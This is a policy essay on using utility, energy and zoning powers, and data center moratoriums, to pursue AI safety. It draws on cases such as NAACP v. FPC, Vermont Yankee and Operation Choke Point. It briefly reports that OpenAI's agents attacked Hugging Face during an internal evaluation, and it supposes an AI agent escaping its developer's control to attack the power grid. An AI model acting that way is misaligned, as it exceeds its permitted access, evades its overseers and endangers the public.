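AI safety advocates could still join these campaigns, and some residents fear AI itself. But officials would have strong reasons to first settle the complaints that draw the most people to hearings. Once they do, many residents will be satisfied, and the advocates will have lost most of their allies.

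### Agencies that promoted the industries they policed

A dedicated AI agency would avoid the conflict between safety and local growth, but it could become dependent on AI developers instead. These developers are few and rich, and they could concentrate their lobbying on an agency that oversees only their industry. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control the entry of new rivals. Large developers might therefore welcome licenses that smaller companies couldn't afford.

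The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a more specific warning about agencies that must both promote an industry and keep it safe. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave it both jobs for civilian nuclear power. In hearings in 1972 and 1973 on reactors' emergency cooling systems, experts from the AEC's own laboratories voiced doubts that the agency had not shared with the public. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate agency.

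The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in revenue from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The department then broke up the service, separating leasing, safety enforcement and revenue collection.

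A newspaper columnist called the service a "rubber stamp for BP", the company that had leased the well. Carpenter and Moss quote this and allow that capture was plausible there, but they insist that it is far from proven. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan has argued that the service mostly followed what politicians and the public wanted, which was more oil and more revenue. If Carrigan is right, a split mandate can weaken safety without any improper influence from the industry. Officials can measure oil production and revenue every month, but they get little credit for preventing an accident. An AI agency that had to both increase investment and prevent catastrophe would face the same imbalance.

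The Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote aviation until 1996. In May of that year, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Congress removed the duty from the agency's mandate later that year.

Separating the two jobs helped but did not fully solve the problem. The FAA later delegated much of the safety certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An agency that depends on a company for expertise may defer to it even if the agency's mandate is safety. The NRC has also faced pressure to promote the industry it regulates. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

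### A regulator inside the Commerce Department

Some federal bills would give an AI regulator's powers to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business grow. In 2025 President Trump put the department in charge of a program to promote exports of American AI. That June, Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", in addition to its job of telling the government when those technologies are dangerous.

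This arrangement resembles the AEC's. CAISI's staff ultimately report to the Commerce secretary, and a secretary with export targets to meet would have a reason to play down a bad test result.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic is evidence against capture, since it shows that a department can be harsh to an industry it is supposed to promote. But Commerce acted without a published standard, so if it is more lenient with the next developer, outsiders will have no benchmark for judging whether safety or influence explains the difference.

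Congress could reduce this danger by putting the regulator outside Commerce, making safety its main legal duty, and requiring it to publish its tests and the reasons for its decisions. Commerce could continue promoting AI exports. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to check developers' claims itself, or it could end up depending on developers as the FAA depended on Boeing.

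## Would it be legitimate to use energy and land powers for AI safety?

An agency with excellent staff and no ties to developers could still have no right to decide whether an AI model is safe enough to build. The charge that piggybacking is illegitimate combines three complaints:

- Lack of authority: the legislature gave the agency its powers for another purpose.
- Lack of candor: officials act because of AI risk but give a permitted reason, such as noise or cost.
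- The wrong public: a body that answers to one county, or looks after one utility's customers, makes a decision that affects everyone.

A new statute could give energy and land-use regulators the authority to enforce AI safety rules, but it wouldn't make a township board a suitable body to decide for the whole country.

### What "public interest" means in an energy law

Fifty years ago, in a case about a goal at least as hard to oppose as AI safety, the Supreme Court rejected the kind of reasoning a utility commission might use to conclude that it already has the authority it needs. The commission might reason that utility laws often tell it to act in the public interest, and that preventing a catastrophe is plainly in the public interest.

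In 1972 the NAACP and several other organizations asked the Federal Power Commission (FPC), FERC's predecessor, to forbid job discrimination by the companies it regulated. Their proposed rule would have required affirmative action programs and let workers bring complaints to the commission. The FPC replied that its statutes were about economic regulation and gave it no such power.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), Justice Potter Stewart wrote that Congress clearly could give the Federal Power Commission the job of combating employment discrimination, and that the only question was whether it had. He held that the words "public interest" in a regulatory statute are "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare" but take their meaning from the statute's purposes. The main purpose of the federal power and gas laws was to secure plentiful energy at reasonable prices,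 and nobody could point to any sign that Congress also had employment discrimination in mind. None of the justices who took part dissented.

Almost the same argument applies to AI safety. The ruling interprets federal statutes, so a state court could read its own utility law more broadly, especially if the legislature gave the commission wider duties. But a commission that relied only on the phrase "public interest" would take a large legal risk.

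The justices did leave the FPC a narrow role, because it had to keep unnecessary and illegal costs out of customers' rates. If a company had to pay back wages for discrimination, it had paid twice for the same work, and the FPC should not let it pass on the second payment. A similar argument could apply to AI. Suppose a utility builds gas plants for a campus, and a court later orders the developer to stop training there. Other customers might have to pay for the idle plants, so a commission could ask about that risk and demand collateral against it. Michigan's minimum bills already cover part of it.

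The justices limited this argument to costs that a court or the responsible agency had quantified or could quantify. Justice Lewis Powell added that the cost of strikes, boycotts or demoralized workers would be too speculative to use in setting rates. The expected cost of an AI catastrophe is more speculative than any of those. A utility commission could therefore use this argument mainly after another body had ruled against the developer.

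A regulator can also take up a new goal that is closely tied to its own purpose. Stewart noted that the Federal Communications Commission could justify its rules on broadcasters' hiring because it had to ensure that their programs reflected the tastes and views of minority groups. Utility commissions have one such link to AI risk, because an AI agent that escaped its developer's control could attack the power grid. But the agent could do that from any data center in the world, so the link supports better cybersecurity at utilities and gives a commission little reason to set conditions on one data center campus.

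Planning boards have a similar problem. In its survey *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects some developers to argue that permit conditions lack a sufficient connection to a project's impacts, but thinks such claims would need extraordinary facts to succeed. Still, a rule about testing models doesn't clearly concern a building's effects on its neighbors, as a noise limit does.

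### "Another word for safety"

Officials who lack authority to act on AI risk may be tempted to give a different reason for using their energy or land powers. Two court cases about nuclear power had opposite results, largely because of what legislators had said about their reasons.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government alone regulates radiation safety, while states decide whether they need a power plant, what kind, and where it goes. California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission determined that there was a long-term way to dispose of spent fuel. A legislative committee had given the economic reason that, without one, storage space would run out and reactors might have to shut down or become unpredictably expensive.

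The utility PG&E argued that the ban was really about safety. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted California's economic explanation and upheld the law. The unanimous decision surprised many observers, according to *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983). But the Court also warned that a state ban based on safety concerns would be invalid.

Vermont's legislators knew about that warning when they passed laws in 2005 and 2006 on Vermont Yankee, a nuclear plant owned by a sister company of Entergy Louisiana. The plant's 40-year license was due to expire in March 2012, and the laws barred it from storing new waste or running after that date without the legislature's approval. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed the license for 20 years, but the legislature never gave its approval, and the owner sued.

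Vermont told the court that it wanted cheaper power and more renewable energy. The appeals judges did not find this plausible (*Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, 2013, FindLaw). The plant sold its power on an open wholesale market, so Vermont's utilities could already buy cheaper or greener power elsewhere. The trial judge had also reviewed many hours of recorded debates and hearings. A Senate committee chair, told that the state could not regulate radiation safety, replied, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." During work on the earlier law, a House member told a colleague that they could talk only about economics and aesthetics.

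Vermont also made its decision harder to challenge. The 2005 law relied on a side agreement for many of its safety demands, and in that agreement the owner gave up its right to argue that federal law overrode the authority of the state's Public Service Board. The board had made the decisions about the plant, and the owner could have appealed them to the Vermont Supreme Court. The new laws gave the final say to the legislature, which could close the plant by doing nothing, without review by any court. The judges struck down the 2006 law and the main provisions of the 2005 law.

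Judge Carney (2013) agreed only reluctantly. In her separate opinion, she distinguished between a state telling a nuclear plant which backup generator to use and a state deciding it no longer wants the plant. She thought Congress had clearly ruled out the first but doubted that it had ruled out the second, even where the state was worried about safety. She also pointed out that a test based on motive encourages states to hide their worries. California's legislators may have had many of the same fears as Vermont's, but they left a legislative record that was easier to defend in court.

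No federal law now reserves AI safety to the federal government, as the Atomic Energy Act does for radiation safety, so a state can cite AI risk as its reason without losing in court on that ground alone. Congress could change this by passing the draft Great American AI Act, which would block state laws on AI development but not zoning codes. Officials who wanted to stop a data center campus because of AI risk would then be legally safer citing its water use, which is the incentive Carney described.

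Disguising a safety decision would also defeat its purpose. If the board refuses a campus because of its water use, the developer can install a recycling system and apply again. The board must then find another excuse or approve the campus without having reduced the AI risk. Outside experts can't correct a mistaken safety argument that nobody has made in public, and the developer never learns which safeguard would have satisfied the board.

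The simplest reply to the complaints about authority and candor is that a legislature can openly give an energy or land-use agency the job of enforcing AI safety rules. State legislatures are already active on data centers. WilmerHale counts more than 200 state bills in 2025, of which more than 40 became law. But much of piggybacking's appeal is that it avoids the wait for a new statute, and this approach needs one. A legislature with enough votes to add AI safety to its utility code could probably give the work to a more suitable agency instead, though amending an existing code may still be easier than founding and funding a new office.

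### What agencies do with an extra goal

Even if a legislature openly adds AI safety to a commission's duties, the commission may neglect it. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) explains why this can happen without bribery, industry influence or bad faith.

Biber, a law professor, treats the legislature as an employer that can't watch everything its employee does, so it rewards or punishes an agency for results it can measure. Work on one goal can also make another harder to achieve. An agency in this position will tend to do too much for goals that are easy to measure and too little for those that are hard to measure and interfere with its main work. Agencies also hire and train people for their original mission, and the resulting habits make the problem worse.

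Biber's main example is the U.S. Forest Service. In 1960 Congress told it to manage the national forests for wildlife, recreation and grazing as well as for timber and water. In 1976 Congress added specific duties to protect soil and the diversity of species. But the service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s, often doing substantial environmental damage. Biologists began to worry in the 1970s about logging's effect on the spotted owl, but the service was slow to collect information about the bird, which is much harder to count than logs. Biber notes that congressional committees and President Reagan were also pressing for more timber, so the example isn't a clean test of the theory.

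A utility commission resembles the Forest Service in this respect. It can count power failures, but nobody can tell how much a safety condition reduced the chance of a catastrophe. A strict condition might also drive away a project that the governor wants. If Biber is right, the commission would put AI safety last, even if no utility had captured it.

It also predicts that agencies will overuse measures that serve two goals. Refusing a campus could please customers angry about their bills and count as action on AI risk. It would also take no AI expertise, whereas checking how a developer protects its model weights would take a lot and do nothing for bills. A commission under pressure over prices might therefore refuse more projects in the name of safety while learning very little about the safety of the ones it approved.

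When an agency neglects a goal, Biber suggests that legislators can split the agency, take decisions back, or order it to measure that goal better. They can also bring in a second agency, either to comment or to make binding decisions. The Fish and Wildlife Service has the binding role when other federal agencies' projects threaten endangered species. According to Biber, binding review protects the neglected goal better than comments do, but it brings more lawsuits and delay.

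### Operation Choke Point

Mission creep can also do harm when an agency pursues the extra goal eagerly. In Operation Choke Point, federal officials tried to stop consumer fraud by pressuring banks, and law-abiding businesses lost their accounts.

Justice Department lawyers proposed Operation Choke Point in November 2012. They reasoned that fraudulent companies need the banking system to take money from their victims, so the government could stop many frauds at once by going after the banks and payment processors that gave them access. Between February and August 2013, the department issued 60 subpoenas under a 1989 law that Congress had written to punish fraud affecting banks. *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, quotes an internal memo in which officials admitted that the banks under investigation had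 suffered no actual losses. The department's theory was that the risks of doing business with a fraudulent merchant were enough to "affect" a bank.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, had separately published a list of merchants associated with high-risk activities, which included gun sellers and coin dealers alongside Ponzi schemes. Banks began closing accounts. In January 2014 Bank of America told one business that it was closing the business's checking account, citing "current regulatory trends" in the industry. Justice Department officials knew that banks might be dropping legitimate lenders too, but they wrote that those lenders could sort this out with their banks.

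The operation's defenders have a fair case. The department said it was pursuing fraud and did not want to discourage lawful business. Its officials reported that banks had dropped online payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans, after finding substantial questions about the loans' legality. In 2015 the department's internal ethics office found no misconduct and no improper targeting of lawful businesses, Lynch reported for Reuters. But the same review found that some staff were "clearly pleased" by the effect on payday lenders, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

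*The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015), by the FDIC's own Office of Inspector General, also contradicts part of the House report. The inspectors reviewed 23 banks and found that the FDIC had played an inconsequential part in the operation and had acted within its broad legal authority. Except with payday lenders, they found no instance of the FDIC pressing one of these banks to refuse a merchant on the list. But some bankers believed the agency disapproved of those merchants, and FDIC staff had used informal persuasion against payday lending. The inspectors asked whether anyone was supervising that persuasion closely enough, and whether a bank had any real remedy if officials misused it.

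Utilities could react to hints from a commission as the banks did to hints from their regulators. If a utility heard that its commissioners disliked frontier AI, it might delay connecting any large computing customer, including a university that has never trained a frontier model. The utility would have no reason to work out which customers the commissioners had in mind, and the university would have no order to challenge.

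The backlash lasted years longer than the operation. The FDIC withdrew its list, and the Justice Department ended the operation in August 2017 after pressure from Congress, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Operation Choke Point Terminated* (2017). The FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders in 2019. In April 2026 the FDIC and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, adopted a rule that bars them from acting against a bank because of "reputation risk", which had been the FDIC's main stated objection to some banks' work for payday lenders. The rule took effect on June 9, according to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026). Choke Point is not its only cause, because the rule is also part of President Trump's wider campaign against "debanking". But regulators who stretch a power can lose it for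 ordinary purposes too. If a utility commission used its contract reviews for AI safety, it might provoke a legislature into weakening those reviews, which would leave household customers less protected from the cost of data centers.

The power could also pass to officials with other aims. The House report quotes the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who warned that a later administration could use the same pressure against abortion clinics or environmental groups. A governor who disliked an AI company's politics could similarly use a vague safety power over its electricity to put pressure on the company.

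### Whose consent counts?

The American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World* says the AI build-out "has global implications but highly localized land use impacts". Zoning gives a voice to the people affected locally. If zoning decisions also considered AI safety, the residents of Saline Township would have a say over a risk to everyone else, including people in Detroit or Delhi who would have no say.

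Defenders of local control can answer that these residents have at least some say, because they can attend the hearing, question the developer and vote out the township board. By contrast, an appointed official sent the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic without a hearing. A federal office also cannot grant a "social license" on a community's behalf. The American Planning Association uses that term to mean that neighbors accept a land use when they see its value and trust the operator to act in good faith.

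This defense works better for city councils and township boards than for most of the other bodies. Planning board members are usually appointed, as are utility commissioners in most states. The Commerce secretary also answers to a president elected by the whole country, while people outside a township can't vote for its board.

Carney's distinction between running a plant and hosting it is useful here. A community has a strong claim to decide what it will host, and fear of AI seems as respectable a reason to refuse as dislike of how a building looks. It has a much weaker claim to tell OpenAI how to test models that people use all over the world. If every community set such rules, a developer with campuses in five states could face five conflicting sets. Chief Justice Warren Burger raised a similar objection in NAACP v. FPC, noting that Congress had put one federal commission in charge of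 job discrimination and that a second regulator could easily contradict it.

A township that welcomes a data center campus can accept the noise and traffic for its residents, but it can't accept the risk of a pandemic for everyone else.

### Acting before there is a law

A grave risk might justify using whatever lawful power is available until a legislature can act. If officials had good evidence that a training run would produce a model that could help novices make a pandemic virus, it would be hard to blame them for delaying a permit they could otherwise have granted. Unlike a pandemic, the delay could be reversed later.

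This is a good moral argument, but it doesn't create legal authority. In NAACP v. FPC, the justices agreed that ending discrimination was an important national goal but still refused to let the agency pursue it. A serious danger can justify broadly interpreting a power the agency arguably has, but an official who invents a power will probably lose in court and may discredit the safety concern along with the order.

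The emergency argument also requires that the power used can reduce the danger and that no other body is better placed to act. Energy and land-use powers rarely meet either requirement. Delaying a permit for new turbines does not stop a training run that the developer can move to existing chips, and the Commerce Department has already shown that it can act within hours. The argument is more plausible for a short halt to new construction while a legislature writes a law, because a permit decision can delay construction.

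### Conditions for acceptable use

If officials do use energy or land powers for AI safety, they can avoid the worst features of Vermont's laws and Operation Choke Point.

An agency that uses energy or land powers for AI safety should say so in its order. The order should name the AI risk, cite the evidence for it, describe what the applicant could do to win approval, and identify the statute that allows the agency to consider the risk. If the agency's lawyers can't find such a statute, the agency should ask the legislature for one instead of justifying the order on other grounds.

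A hearing should come before the decision, or within days of it if the danger is immediate. The AI developer should have the right to take part even when the formal applicant is a utility or a landowner. People from outside the county should also be able to give evidence, since they share the risk. They wouldn't get a vote, but local officials would have to hear their evidence and respond to it.

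The applicant must be able to appeal to a court or another body that can see the evidence, so the agency has to put every demand in a formal order. A judge cannot review a phone call in which a commissioner suggests that a utility reconsider a customer. The FDIC's inspectors were worried about similar persuasion.

Finally, the measure should expire. Counties already set time limits on data center pauses. Frederick County, Maryland, stopped accepting new data centers for six months and then adopted a map of where they could go, while Baltimore County's pause lasts until a study is finished, or 2027 at the latest, according to WilmerHale. An end date especially suits AI because the models that caused the concern may be obsolete within a year. It also limits the harm a mistake can do, though even six months is expensive for a developer with billions of dollars of chips on order.

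An expiry date does little good if the agency can keep renewing its own order. Only the legislature should be able to extend the order, so that elected members have to vote on whether the agency should have this job.

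## What do data center moratoriums show about this strategy?

A legislature can also use data centers to get AI safety rules without relying on the judgment of a planning board or utility commission. It can halt construction itself until a safety law passes. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill in March 2026 that would do this nationwide. The bill's text cites AI risk as a reason for the halt, so critics could not fairly accuse its sponsors of using water or noise as a pretext for a safety decision.

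### What the federal bill would stop

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), numbered S. 4214, would halt work on every "artificial intelligence data center" in the country. A site counts as one if it meets either of two tests:

- Someone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined.
- It has more than 20 MW of capacity or peak load, and its equipment either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools the hardware with liquid.

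The 20 MW threshold applies only to the second test, so the bill could cover a 6 MW building that trains models. It would also cover many sites with no link to frontier AI. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, points out in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that ordinary cloud and business data centers can have the same dense racks, and that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025.

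The bill would make builders stop work on half-finished sites as well as new ones. It would also bar "upgrading" existing data centers. It doesn't define an upgrade, but it counts server racks as part of a data center, so officials could plausibly stop an operator from replacing old chips with faster ones. Officials usually can't do that through zoning or utility permits.

The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each site's water, electricity, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies, and could issue subpoenas and inspect the sites. The reports wouldn't have to cover who uses the chips or what they train.

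Finally, the Commerce Department would have to block certain exports to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands in the United States. The ban would cover chips, computers and networking equipment for use in AI data centers or for large-scale AI outside them.

### What would end the halt

Congress would have to pass one or more laws that do all of the following:

- require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten "the future of humanity", among other things;
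- prevent job losses from AI and share AI companies' wealth with the public;
- ensure that new or upgraded data centers do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- let affected communities approve or reject each project;
- deny the projects government subsidies and make them create union jobs with strong labor standards.

One of those laws would also have to say expressly that the moratorium is over.

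Only the first condition is an AI safety rule, and it applies when a company releases a product. Congress could satisfy it without regulating training or a developer's internal use of its models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a law that met this condition might not have prevented the attack.

The conditions wouldn't bind Congress either, because a later majority could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law without meeting any of them. They are a public promise by the bill's supporters about what they would accept in exchange for letting construction resume.

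### The sponsors and the midterm elections

Sanders introduced the Senate bill alone. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York followed with the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) names nine cosponsors. By the end of August, the House bill had a total of 15 sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026).

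The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which was preparing to vote on data center energy legislation that summer. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reports that a moratorium was not under consideration, even though the committee's top Democrat, Frank Pallone, had just endorsed one.

In November Democrats won a large majority in the House and took control of the Senate. On November 17, Representatives Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree called for the moratorium outside the Capitol with two newly elected members, Adam Hamawy and Will Lawrence. The environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted the event. According to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), McGovern accused the White House of being asleep at the switch on AI, while Pingree talked about energy prices, the grid, air, water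 and health.

The election improves the bill's prospects in the House, since Pallone and McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, would normally become chairmen in January. But the bill expires with the current Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centers, could veto it if it passes.

The week after the election, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress passes "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases" (Merino, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*, 2026). That condition concerned only electricity rates, although Hawley also worries about AI itself. He opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's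 allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026).

### New York's pause

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide pause on permitting for large data centers. It requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to hold applications for discretionary environmental permits from data centers that could use 50 MW or more. Hochul described the pause as lasting up to one year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It lasts until another state department completes a statewide environmental study.

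The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists quantum computing, biomedical research and Empire AI, the state's AI research consortium, among the exempt uses. Projects can also go ahead if the department had already declared their applications complete or if they need only local approval.

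New York's executive order pausing data center permits does not list AI safety among its reasons. Its stated rationale is that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for the grid upgrades large customers need, and it cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests waiting to connect. The study must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

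State legislators had already passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20 MW threshold for large data centers and rules on renewable energy, labor and public hearings. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk in early December. None of the bill's provisions that DLA Piper describes concerns AI safety. New York does have a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, but legislators passed it separately and without needing to stop construction.

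### The AI Now Institute's toolkit

The campaign groups behind many of these proposals also give mostly local and economic reasons. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) recommends moratoriums at the local, state and federal levels. In its introduction, the toolkit objects to data centers because they use up natural resources, pollute, raise energy bills, divert tax money from other needs and bring fewer economic benefits than promised. For each level of government, it includes chapters on protecting people from AI harms, but these come at the end of long lists of measures on zoning, water, energy and taxes.

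More than 40 groups endorsed the state and local recommendations. They include Greenpeace USA, Good Jobs First and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and none works mainly on catastrophic AI risk.

The toolkit also tells campaigners that rules on water, energy or air can both limit a data center's effects and restrict development the community doesn't want. That is legitimate if the community really objects to the building. But someone who used a water rule to stop an AI model would have the problem Vermont had in court, where judges did not believe the state's stated reasons.

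### A halt as a bargaining chip

The bargaining argument for a moratorium is that it would give companies that oppose safety rules a reason to lobby for a safety law. These companies can now keep building while Congress argues, but under a moratorium they would lose money every month that Congress didn't act. A gigawatt campus costs about $44 billion, and a company that had to stop partway through would have much of that tied up in a site it couldn't use.

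The threat of a moratorium might help win AI safety rules even if Bernie Sanders's bill never passes. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and has received $20 million from Anthropic. In March Carson warned that if the White House failed to get the limited rules it wanted, "plan B is Bernie at the moment", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. A company that expected a Democratic Congress might prefer to accept moderate rules early.

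A federal halt would also stop every American developer at once, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by slowing down. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said early in 2026 that they could support slowing down if others did too. Both were also thinking of developers in other countries, whom an American law cannot stop.

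This is a reasonable theory of bargaining, but the Sanders bill applies it poorly because some of its conditions are outside companies' control. Anthropic or OpenAI could accept government review of every product on the first day of the halt and would still have to wait for Congress to settle how to share AI's wealth, which Congress might never do. If companies see no realistic way to satisfy the conditions, they will do better to lobby for repeal.

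The halt would also hurt some companies far more than others. A developer that already has plenty of computing power would have to put off expanding, but smaller rivals might lose their chance to catch up. Owners of finished data centers could charge more for space because nobody would be allowed to add any. Some of the richest companies might therefore tolerate a halt for a long time.

Companies will also concede less if they expect a moratorium to end soon. In September, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced a moratorium on approving data centers. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, predicted during the campaign that he would lift it right after the election. *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026) reports that Hinojosa won and that Abbott had lifted the moratorium by late November. Hinojosa has promised a new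 one in January. An act of Congress would be harder to undo than a governor's announcement, but developers could still hope to outlast it.

Pressure over data centers has already led technology companies to make one national concession. They offered voters cheaper electricity in response to complaints about electricity, and the concession had nothing to do with safety. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that in March the companies signed "ratepayer protection pledges" at the White House, promising to buy, bring or build the power their projects need.

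### Would a halt slow the models now in training?

A construction halt would have little effect on models already in training, because existing data centers would keep running. The largest developers also already have enough chips for many training runs above 10^26 operations. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a year-long freeze might delay frontier AI by only months, because labs would spend their money on better research using the chips they have. They could also prepare power supplies for when construction resumed.

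The effect would grow the longer the halt lasted. The computing power of the largest AI campus has doubled about every seven months. If that pace would otherwise have continued, a one-year freeze would leave the largest campus with about 30% of the computing power it would have had, and labs would have far less to use for experiments. The federal bill might limit computing power sooner than most moratoriums because it covers upgrades and work already under way.

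A commenter on the LessWrong post raised another danger, which researchers call an overhang. Labs could keep finding better training methods during the halt while chipmakers keep designing faster chips. When the halt ends, developers could quickly combine both, and their models might improve more suddenly than if construction had never stopped. Safety researchers would then have less time to react, despite the time they gained during the halt.

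New York's pause is much less likely to affect frontier training. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause* reports that the New York–New Jersey market had 657 MW of data centers in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia. A developer that can't build in New York can choose from many bigger markets.

### Would building move abroad?

The easiest option for developers is to move within the United States, and this has already happened. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues for national action partly because developers respond to local opposition by choosing nearby places with weaker protections. It cites a Memphis project that moved across the state line.

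Purser expects a national halt to push construction overseas in the same way. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, but construction continued elsewhere in the region, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon committing billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This shows that Singapore could not hold back construction in the region by itself, though it doesn't prove that the pause caused the spending in neighboring countries, since demand was growing everywhere.

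Other countries couldn't quickly replace what the United States stopped building. Asterisk cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That increase is about equal to the capacity Microsoft's Fairwater site alone should have in 2028. The Gulf states would probably speed up their plans in response to an American halt, but they would still need power plants, builders and chips.

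The bill's export ban is meant to deny chips to countries without comparable laws. In the short run this is a serious obstacle, because American companies design most of the best AI chips. But hardly any country requires approval of AI products before release, sets union requirements, and gives localities a veto over data centers, so the ban would cut off most of the world, including allies, unless officials read "comparable" very loosely. Purser objects to forcing American labor and environmental priorities on other countries, and warns that long export controls encourage countries such as China to make their own chips.

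Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, opposes a national halt because he thinks it would hand AI over to China. The export ban does not resolve that objection, because China could keep building with the chips it already has and those it makes itself. A six-month pause would reduce the American lead much less than one that lasted until Congress agreed on how to share AI's wealth.

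### Would a deal on electricity bills end the coalition?

Moratoriums are popular enough to be useful to AI safety advocates. In a Gallup poll published in May, nearly three-fourths of Americans opposed building data centers in their area, including over 60% of Republicans, according to Inside Climate News. A Pew Research Center poll helps explain the opposition. Respondents had negative views of data centers' effects on the environment, energy costs and the quality of life nearby, but felt more positive about their economic effects, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

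All the harms that Pew's respondents complained about come from the building and its power supply. Some people surely fear AI itself too, but these answers don't measure how many.

The conditions that politicians have set for ending their halts point the same way.

| Halt | Status in December 2026 | What would end it | Does it require AI safety rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | In committee | Laws on product approval, jobs, bills, the environment, local vetoes, subsidies and union work | Yes, among other conditions |
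| Hawley's federal moratorium | Proposed | A guarantee of no rate increases | No |
| Senator Raphael Warnock's moratorium for Georgia | Proposed | Lifted for projects that don't raise bills, pollute, or use secrecy agreements and sweetheart deals | No |
| New York's executive order | In force | A finished environmental study | No |
| Abbott's moratorium in Texas | Lifted in November | The governor's decision | No |

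Only the Sanders bill would block data center construction until Congress passed an AI safety law. Under Warnock's plan, a developer could get a project exempted from the halt by paying for its power and water and dealing openly with residents, even if the developer's models were dangerous.

Congress has also come close to a deal that addresses only electricity bills. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, wrote a Ratepayer Protection Act that would have made technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment their data centers need. Some Republicans wanted to give it priority in September (Everett, 2026, *Some Republicans push to prioritize Husted data center bill*). Opponents blocked it in the Senate, but Trump had said he would sign it, Newsweek reports. If a similar bill passed in 2027, Hawley would have most of what his spokesperson asked for.

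Such a law might not satisfy everyone. The companies' pledges in March did not stop opposition from growing, perhaps because nobody could enforce them. Cheap power also wouldn't reduce a data center's noise or water use. Food & Water Watch would probably keep campaigning. It wanted a moratorium of close to three years in New York, and its *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) also blames AI for lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration. Those complaints go well beyond electricity, but they don't include a demand to test models or secure their weights.

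Sanders might hold out for safety rules longer than his allies would. The first line of the March announcement described a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", from which a reader of Asterisk inferred that Sanders would be least willing to give up AI safety. By June the emphasis had shifted a little. Sanders ended his summary of the dangers with "the future of humanity", while Ocasio-Cortez ended hers with "long-term economic and social stability", though she still spoke of AI's "existential harm".

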